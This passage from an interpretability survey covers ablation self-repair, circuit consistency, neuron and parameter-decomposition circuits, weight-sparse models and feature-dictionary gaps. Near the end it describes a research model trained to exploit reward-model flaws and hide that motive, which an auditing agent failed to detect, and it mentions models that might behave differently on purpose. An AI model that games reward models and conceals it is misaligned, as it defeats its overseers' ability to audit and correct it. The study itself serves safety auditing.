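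Repair can also come from later components that normally counteract the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair in this way, but the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

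A more recent experiment separates these effects. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used prompts like the one about Mary and John and measured the score for the right name minus the score for the repeated one. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the repair into three parts:

$$D - H = R + B + N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that Gupta and colleagues removed, and $H$ is the actual loss. $R$ is the repair from heads that now suppress the predicted name less than usual, $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 and other heads and MLPs for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for normalisation. This is less than the earlier estimate suggests, but the two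 are hard to compare because Gupta and colleagues studied a single task and removed ten heads at once.

They also measured the loss while preventing the suppressing heads and the most important backup heads from responding. The table gives the results for three sizes of the language model Pythia, where a negative loss means that the model did better:

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Loss after ordinary ablation | Loss with those heads held fixed |
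|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The retrieval heads in the smallest model contributed a lot, but an ordinary ablation would have made them look useless because the other heads made up for their absence. This repair hid less of the loss in the larger models. That may not hold for much larger models or for other tasks.

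Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. In their account, certain components oppose an important signal all the time, and weakening the signal merely weakens their opposition. They tested this on models that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal that separates true from false. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of this signal and measured how much another component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict:

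$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The important neurons have their normal values at $\lambda = 1$, carry no information about truth at $\lambda = 0$, and have the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer at $\lambda = -1$. If $\text{own}_r$ is −0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the component contributes −1.5 in a normal run ($\lambda = 1$) and −0.5 when the signal is absent ($\lambda = 0$). Removing the signal raises the component's contribution by 1, even though the component still follows the same rule.

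In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 components the researchers tested depended reliably on the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. These proportions may not hold for other components, because the researchers chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the formula, and all seven opposed the signal. Some heads that seem to take over after an ablation may therefore have been active before it.

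Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked. But they replaced the signal with its opposite rather than deleting it, so the residual vector did not necessarily get shorter. They still recommend controlling for normalisation when deleting a component.

The same work shows why setting an activation to zero can be a poor way to remove information. Suppose an important neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. A value of 2 would be neutral. Setting the neuron to 0 would push the model towards "false" on both statements, because 0 is even further from the "true" value of 3 than the usual "false" value of 1 is.

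Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. So even without any ablation, a head can write strongly in a feature's direction and have the next layer cancel part of its contribution.

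### Are circuits consistent and specific?

If a set of components really serves a task, it should matter on most examples of that task and less on other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls these properties *consistency* and *specificity*. It tests both on six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and the indirect-object task, in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters.

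For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the most influence on the answer. A task's circuit was the set of units selected in at least half of its examples. They measured consistency as the share of each example's selected units that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit and those of the other five tasks, and compared the drops in accuracy on that task. If removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the others lowered it by 55 on average, the specificity gap would be 5 points.

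When the units were whole attention heads and MLPs, the circuits were consistent but not specific. With one widely used method of estimating influence, the median overlap between an example's circuit and the task's was 88.6%, while the average specificity gap was only 0.7 points. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent, with an overlap of 3.9% and a gap of 29.4 points.

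One might expect SAE features to be both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with features in Gemma-2-2B, and found that they behaved much like neurons:

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Overlap with the task's circuit | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
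| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Feature circuits did have the advantage of being about a tenth the size of neuron circuits. Li and Subramani also tried a dictionary four times as large on three tasks, but it did not make the feature circuits more consistent.

Researchers who keep only the features that many examples share can miss features that strongly affect the answer. In the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 shared features left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own most influential features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from one example to the next.

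The results for heads and MLPs provide limited evidence about attention heads. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the units in those circuits were MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 17 units belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and three of them were heads. One attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to task-relevant tokens whatever the task. This is a small case study, but it fits the finding that the multiple-choice head selects relevant content in general. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) also reports that some heads serve several different relations between words.

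Whether a head belongs to a circuit can also depend on how researchers estimate its influence. Li and Subramani compared circuits found with two methods, measuring overlap as the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits of heads and MLPs that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while those that one method found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A head's appearance in a circuit is therefore weak evidence that it does something specific to the task.

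### Checks for a claim about a head

A claim that a head serves a concept should pass four kinds of check:

1. The effect should be larger than that of random heads, including heads matched for layer and other relevant properties. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) studied five heads selected for a copying task. On new examples, they had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. The choice of control can matter. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), one set of heads beat all 20 random sets matched for both layer and attention to the image, but not all of those matched for layer alone. Features need controls too, which is why Goldberg and colleagues compared each concept with 5,000 random directions.

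2. Weakening the head should reduce the behaviour, and moderately amplifying it should usually have the opposite effect. Replacing the head's output with one from other text is generally safer than setting it to zero. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding normalisation fixed. If the ablation has little effect, researchers should repeat it with the later heads held at their normal outputs before concluding that the head is unimportant. And because a head can have several jobs, it helps to remove only the part of its output that lies along the feature's direction. If the behaviour survives, something else that the head writes may have been responsible for the original effect.

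3. The concept should account for most of what the head does on ordinary text. The sample should include moderate activity as well as the strongest examples, and someone should write down a description of the head and test its predictions on new text. This has become easier for open models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

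4. Changing the head should have little effect on unrelated tasks. The copying heads beat both sets of random heads, but the evidence that their effect was specific to copying was only suggestive, because some of it could have come from general disruption. The Sudoku experiment handled this well by measuring illegal moves both in a head's own region and in a similar region elsewhere. For the French heads, a comparable test would be whether reversing them leaves the model's Spanish and arithmetic intact.

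## Can circuits be found without a learned dictionary of features?

SAEs and transcoders are extra networks that need training, and a circuit built from them is accurate only to the extent that the dictionary matches the model. Some researchers therefore build circuits from other units. They use the model's own neurons, split up its weights, train a new model with few connections, or take directions from the matrices that control attention. These approaches differ in how much work it takes to find the units.

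### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement needed far more neurons than SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons used the wrong vector. Earlier work used the entries of the MLP's output, after the multiplication by $W_2$, instead of the neurons themselves, which are the entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$.

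Suppose one neuron is active at strength 2 and has output weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It adds (1, −1, 1, 1) to the residual stream. Preserving this effect takes one unit in a circuit made of neurons but four in a circuit made of output entries, and a real residual stream has thousands of entries. The output entries also lack the nonlinearity that encourages features to line up with neurons.

Arora and colleagues tested this on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, with the same four sentence types as Marks and colleagues. For each type, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by their estimated effect on the verb, then measured the faithfulness and completeness of circuits made of the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output entries. The high-ranking output entries were concentrated in the last two layers,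 whereas the high-ranking neurons were spread more evenly through the model. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

SAE features still had a small lead over neurons at this point. It disappeared when Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each unit's effect. They had been averaging the gradient over ten points, as Marks and colleagues did, which can be noisy in deep models. They switched to a method called RelP, which takes a single gradient through a simplified model:

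$$\text{attr}(v) = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}.$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation on one sentence, $v'$ is its activation on the matching sentence, and $m_{\text{frozen}}$ is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one. "Frozen" means the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the MLP's nonlinearity keep the values they had on the sentence.

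RelP needs one correction because Llama's MLPs multiply two numbers to get each neuron's activation. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12. RelP therefore halves both terms so that they add up to 6.

With RelP, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also kept their advantage over output entries when the method had no matching sentences. The connections were much less compact. Among the 1,000 highest-ranking neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach faithfulness above 80%, far more than anyone could read.

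They also repeated the Dallas study, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, they excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many positions. They then used RelP to select 257 neurons, each responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest answers. They picked out 23 of these by hand, using automatically generated descriptions. The 23 fell into the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

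Arora and colleagues tested the groups by rescaling their activations. Every group except "state" could change the model's preferred answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. On most questions in the full set, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

### Are some neurons already features?

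These results show that a small, faithful circuit doesn't require a learned dictionary. They are consistent with Olah's argument that people need features to understand a network, because that argument allows a feature to be a single neuron. The search with RelP used no labels, but the explanation of the Dallas answer depended on labels and covered fewer than a tenth of the selected neurons.

The group names also describe their neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". In the grammar circuit, the most influential neuron just before the verb has high values on the English word "it" and strongly negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

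The benchmark can also make neurons look more specialized than they are. Its paired sentences come from templates and differ only in grammatical number, so a neuron that represents number and something unrelated would seem to represent only number. A circuit of 200 neurons is good evidence that few neurons matter to this task, but weak evidence that each of them has one meaning in ordinary text.

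Most likely, some neurons are already features, or close to it, while others are mixtures of features. This agrees with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many transcoder entries in late layers nearly copy single neurons. Arora and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a new dictionary method should compare it with plain neurons. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

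### Structure in the data and structure in the network

Neurons and SAE features are both ways of describing activations. Some researchers think it is a mistake to start with activations, because a pattern in them may come from the data and have nothing to do with what the network computes. For example, a network might receive two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that always lie on a complicated curve in the training data, but treat them as independent. Its activations would still show the curve, since they are calculated from $x$ and $y$, and a researcher could easily mistake the curve for something the network has learned.

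The SAE's objective can also favour the wrong units. Suppose a network represents an object's colour and shape along perpendicular directions of length 1, and later layers read the two separately. The only objects are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An SAE could learn one entry for each colour and one for each shape. A blue square would then activate two entries at strength 1 each, giving a sparsity penalty of 2.

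The dictionary could also have one entry for each kind of object. The sum of the "blue" and "square" directions has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a single "blue square" entry with strength 1.41 reproduces the activation perfectly with a penalty of only 1.41. Training therefore favors the four combinations, even though the network never uses them as units.

A similar problem arises when several neurons jointly compute one function. Ten ReLU neurons can approximate $x^2$ if the next layer adds their outputs with the right weights. Only that weighted sum affects the rest of the network, and the nine directions perpendicular to it are by-products. Studying the ten activations alone would not reveal which direction matters, because that depends on the next layer's weights.

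This objection is strongest against SAEs that use only one layer's activations. A transcoder at least learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, and RelP ranks neurons by their effect on the answer. But RelP can only rank the units it is given. In the $x^2$ example, it would correctly show that all ten neurons matter, but not what quantity they compute together.

The data is also necessary. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. This is a good reason to use the weights to choose the units and the data to find out what those units mean.

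### Splitting the weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to find circuits without a learned dictionary of features. It divides a network's weights into parts so that only a few matter for any given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach on three toy models, but the method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needed less compute, was less sensitive to its settings, and recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a third version to a whole language model.

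The 2026 version writes every weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ from its input and writes the direction $u_c$ to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

The toy model that stores five features as a pentagon has a matrix with one column for each feature. If only feature 1 is present, only column 1 affects the stored vector. The natural decomposition therefore splits the matrix into five pieces, one per column, even though the model stores the features in only two dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition can also recover mechanisms that are spread over several neurons, heads or layers, or that need more than one dimension.

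The method trains a second network to decide which subcomponents matter. For each subcomponent at each token, this network outputs an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1, and the model's output should hardly change whichever number is used.

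The training objective adds up five penalties:

$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta}.$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ measures how much the output changes when the $m_c$ are random, and $L_{\text{adversarial}}$ measures the change when they are optimised to make it as large as possible. $L_{\text{importance}}$ keeps the number of important subcomponents small. $L_{\text{frequency}}$ discourages subcomponents that matter on many inputs, because these might combine several functions, and $L_{\Delta}$ keeps the remainder small.

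The adversarial penalty addresses a weakness of ordinary ablation. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both could look irrelevant under ordinary ablation. Removing just one changes the score by 3, so both count as important under the adversarial penalty.

### How far parameter decomposition has come

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, training used about 10,000, and on average 205 of these were important at each token. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training, so the decomposition loses a good deal of the model's performance.

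Replacing all four MLPs in this way reduced accuracy less than replacing them with equally sparse transcoders, but the advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective. The important subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features in a test where a language model had to pick out the one text that did not belong with the others.

In attention, most subcomponents of the query and key matrices extend across several heads. One head looks like a typical previous-token head, but several others in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. When they removed the interaction between the two from the attention scores, every head that had attended substantially to recent tokens stopped doing so. Searching for individual heads would have identified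 the clearest previous-token head but missed the mechanism it shares with the others.

They also built circuits from subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A circuit of six subcomponents seemed to explain this. One path carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and another recognises from the verb that a pronoun may follow. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search with the adversarial test, it returned 150 subcomponents. The table gives the probability of "her" with all other subcomponents removed, and with a harmful mixture of them restored:

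| Circuit | Others removed | Harmful mixture restored |
|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The small circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the whole model does because it omits paths that favour other words. It is therefore sufficient to produce the answer, but it doesn't fully explain how the model does so. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by removing everything else. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits passed only the weaker kind of test, so they may be incomplete in the same way.

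Nobody knows how strict the adversarial test should be. A strong enough adversary can add up many tiny, irrelevant effects until the output changes, so requiring complete robustness would rule out any short explanation. The present decomposition is far from completely robust. The divergence of the model's predictions from the original rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful mixture to 40 after 320 steps.

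Some subcomponents are also polysemantic. One on the gender path responds to both female names and various scientific texts, and others seemed to have two unrelated functions depending on the sign of their input. Editing subcomponents is possible but still crude. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects.

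### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train a new model whose circuits are easier to find. They start with an ordinary transformer and train it on Python code. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduce the number they keep. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

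"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studies models trained so that most of their weights are zero. It finds a circuit by deleting as many nodes as possible while the model still does well on a narrow task. A node here is a neuron, a single dimension inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Deleting the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance.

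In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the kind of mark to the end of the string.

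Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. One open bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, but two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram.

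Gao and colleagues chose to examine circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Even in these models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also do other things. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this kind of deletion test too weak, and Gao and colleagues agree that it is not a perfect measure of faithfulness.

Individual weights can be hard to interpret as well. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could predict where a weight matters. They removed one MLP weight at a time, and had a language model write a rule for the places in the text where the predictions changed most. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied:

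$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the weight restored} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with the weight removed} - \text{normal loss}}.$$

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the recovery is 0.8. A good rule should also have a recovery near zero when the weight is restored only where the rule doesn't apply. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 0.75 where the rule applied and at most 0.25 elsewhere, and rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

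On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed. In another pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparse training evidently helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that worked. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

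The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making the circuits harder to understand. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones.

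They have therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder with the sparse model's activations as its dictionary, so applying the approach to an existing model brings back the learned dictionary it was meant to avoid.

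### Signals in the attention matrices

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) calculate units for attention without a learned dictionary. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest set of directions that caused this. If those components had not written along those directions, the head would not have attended there. Kamath and colleagues' *QK attribution* addresses a similar question, but it needs an SAE to supply the directions.

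The method of Franco and Crovella takes them from a singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \text{score}_{t,s} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(h_t \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot h_s).$$

Each term pairs one direction on the query side with one on the key side. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 such pairs, far fewer than the number of SAE feature pairs in QK attribution. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already used this decomposition to trace connections between heads in the indirect-object task.

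Suppose a head has two pairs, with $\sigma$ values of 2 and 1. The query-side readings are 1.5 and 0.5, and the key-side readings are 1 and 0.4. The score is 2 × 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.2. If the only competing token has a score of 1, the head gives the attended token a weight of 0.90. Suppose also that an earlier head supplied 1.4 of the first query-side reading of 1.5. Removing that contribution lowers the score to 0.4 and, if the competing score stays the same, the attention weight to 0.35. The earlier head's output along this direction is therefore a signal that caused the attention.

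The search starts with the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards through the heads they depend on. It needs only one forward pass and no second prompt for comparison. The 2025 version chose components and directions separately and used a linear approximation of the softmax. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) made the results more precise. It considers each combination of component and direction, and removes the most influential ones until the actual attention weight falls below a threshold. On the indirect-object task, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges.

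These circuits show that the same heads can receive different signals. In GPT-2 small, they depended strongly on the order of the names in the prompt. When Franco and colleagues gave a model the task in four languages, the circuits shared many components. But the signals between those components were often specific to one language, which a list of important heads would not show.

People still have to find out what the signals mean. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from texts in which it was strong. Another model then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. However, a vague description can pass. In the Dallas example, one signal's label was "predictable continuations", which is much less informative than "Texas" would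 be.

This may be partly because singular vectors on each side are always perpendicular, while features in superposition are not. If a head compares more properties than it has dimensions, at least some of the singular vectors must mix several properties. Each MLP is also a single component in these circuits, so they can show that an MLP supplied a signal but not how the MLP computed that signal.

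### What each approach needs and returns

| Approach | What it needs | What it returns | What someone still has to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The model and its gradients | The neurons that affect an answer | Each neuron, including any unrelated roles |
| Parameter decomposition | A costly training process for each model | Pieces of the weights, and where each piece matters | Each piece, and how the pieces interact |
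| Weight-sparse training | A new model, at 100 to 1,000 times the usual cost | Small circuits of individual weights | Each neuron and channel in the circuit |
| Attention signals | The model and one forward pass per prompt | The components and directions that caused attention | Each direction, and the work of the MLPs |

Neurons and attention signals need the least preparation. These units come from the architecture or a standard calculation, so they take little work to obtain, but a unit may have more than one meaning. Parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training take much more work and are meant to produce better units. Parameter decomposition still learns a dictionary, but of weights instead of activations.

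All four approaches still require interpretation. Researchers labelled the neurons, subcomponents and signals mostly by looking at the texts in which these were active or important. They label SAE features the same way, so the labels can be wrong in the same ways. Arora and colleagues found a group of "Texas" neurons in Llama, much like the group of "Texas" transcoder features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. Researchers would have to apply both methods to one model to learn whether the methods pick out the same underlying feature.

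## How much of a network do the known features explain?

A circuit explains one behaviour, whatever units researchers build it from. Some researchers have hoped to go further by listing every feature in a model and using the list to show that the model will never do a certain thing. Existing lists are far from complete, and it isn't clear that a complete one is possible.

### Showing that a model never lies

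In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah called this hope a "north star" for research and said it had a significant chance of not working. For safety, people want to know that a model will never lie to or manipulate them. That is a claim about every possible input, but tests cover only a sample. If a model tells no lies on 10,000 random prompts, we can be 95% confident that it lies on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, including those on which a model might behave differently on purpose.

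Nobody can go through every input, but a list of features would be finite, even if it had many millions of entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues sketched the idea of going through the features instead in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They hoped it would support claims such as "no feature for deception takes part in these circuits". They didn't expect a safe model to have no such features at all, because a model has to represent deception to understand a novel about a swindler. The plan therefore requires finding the connections between features as well as the features themselves.

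An audit that checks a list of the model's features would fail if the list lacked a relevant feature, if a label were wrong, or if the model could deceive people without using any feature for deception. If there were too many features for people to study, other AI models would have to do much of the auditing. Olah was uneasy about this because the auditors would then rely on models that might need auditing themselves.

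### Concepts without an entry

In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which used sparse autoencoders to extract many interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries but still had gaps. For example, the model could name every borough of London, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. They suspected that the model had orders of magnitude more features than they had found.

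Rare concepts are the hardest to capture. Training favors dictionary entries that reduce the average reconstruction error, and an entry that helps on one token in a billion barely reduces it. A larger dictionary trained on more text would capture more rare concepts, but a safety audit may need to find one that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

A more recent experiment shows how this can matter. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented research paper, which listed 52 supposed flaws shared by reward models (the models that score a language model's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and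 hide this.

An AI agent then had to find out what was wrong with the model. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on general text, the agent could find a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have flaws to exploit. Agents in earlier work had succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents, but an auditor who doesn't already know about those documents can't count on having such an SAE.

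Each missing borough may correspond to a feature in the network that the SAE failed to find, but the network may not have a separate direction for everything it knows. It might instead represent some boroughs as combinations of other properties, such as their location and history.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Gaps in a dictionary contribute to its reconstruction error. A common measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

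$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is $1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$, where $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and 3 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance.

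The unexplained remainder evidently contains information that the model needs, not just noise. Marks and colleagues' circuits performed far worse without the residual stream's error nodes.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, reports that the error shows no sign of going away and that nobody knows how small it would have to be. A drop from 30% to 20% is an improvement, but researchers can't tell from it which questions about the model they can now use the dictionary to answer.

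Even perfect reconstruction would not show that a dictionary explains the network. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, has noted that a wide enough dictionary could have one entry for every activation in its training data. It would reconstruct those activations perfectly but explain nothing, because it would only be a copy of the data.

### Splitting and absorption

There is no obvious size, between too few entries and one for every activation, at which a dictionary is complete. An entry in one dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in their smallest dictionary. A larger one had three, which responded to digits in base64, to letters in base64, and to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

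*Feature splitting* can be informative, because it can reveal features that few people would have thought to look for. But it also means that the number of features found depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network. If each feature might split again, the claim to have found every feature has no clear meaning.

*Feature absorption* is more dangerous because it makes a label look right when it isn't. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active at strength 1 on the word "short". A dictionary with these two directions would incur a sparsity penalty of 2 on that word. The SAE can do better by replacing the second direction with a mixture of both:

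| Dictionary entries | Active on "sand" | Penalty | Active on "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S"; "is *short*" | "Starts with S" | 1 | Both | 2 |
| "Starts with S"; mixture of both | "Starts with S" | 1 | The mixture only | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the lower one has a smaller penalty. Its "starts with S" entry has an exception for "short", even though the network still represents that word's first letter. Researchers have found this kind of exception in dictionaries for real language models.

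Someone who tested the "starts with S" entry on a hundred ordinary words might miss the exception. An entry for lying could likewise stay inactive on one kind of lie because a narrower entry had absorbed it. Adding entries wouldn't necessarily help, since a larger dictionary has more narrow entries that can absorb part of a general one.

### Satisfying answers on a quarter of prompts

A dictionary could also have good coverage and still not explain how the model uses its features. Lindsey and colleagues said that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

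The figure of a quarter is the researchers' own impression, based on prompts they chose. It doesn't mean they understand a quarter of the model, because a satisfying graph can leave out most of the computation, as the Dallas graph probably does. Some of the unsatisfying graphs may also contain something useful.

Each graph also explains the choice of only one token. A model that works as an agent may write thousands of tokens, call other programs and read their results before the behavior of interest occurs. Google DeepMind gives this as one reason why nearly complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach.

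A graph can show that a model used a feature for deception on one prompt, but no number of graphs can rule out that it will do so on another. Even if researchers explained every prompt separately, the explanations might not combine into one that holds for all of them. Connections that hold between features on every input would be more useful, but interference makes them hard to interpret.

### Can a network know something without representing it?

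Better dictionaries might solve some of these problems, but the plan to list every feature also depends on the *strong feature hypothesis*, the assumption that everything a network computes consists of operations on features and that a person could understand each feature separately. A lot of evidence, including most of the experiments described so far, supports the weaker claim that networks represent many interesting things as directions, but it doesn't show that they represent everything this way.

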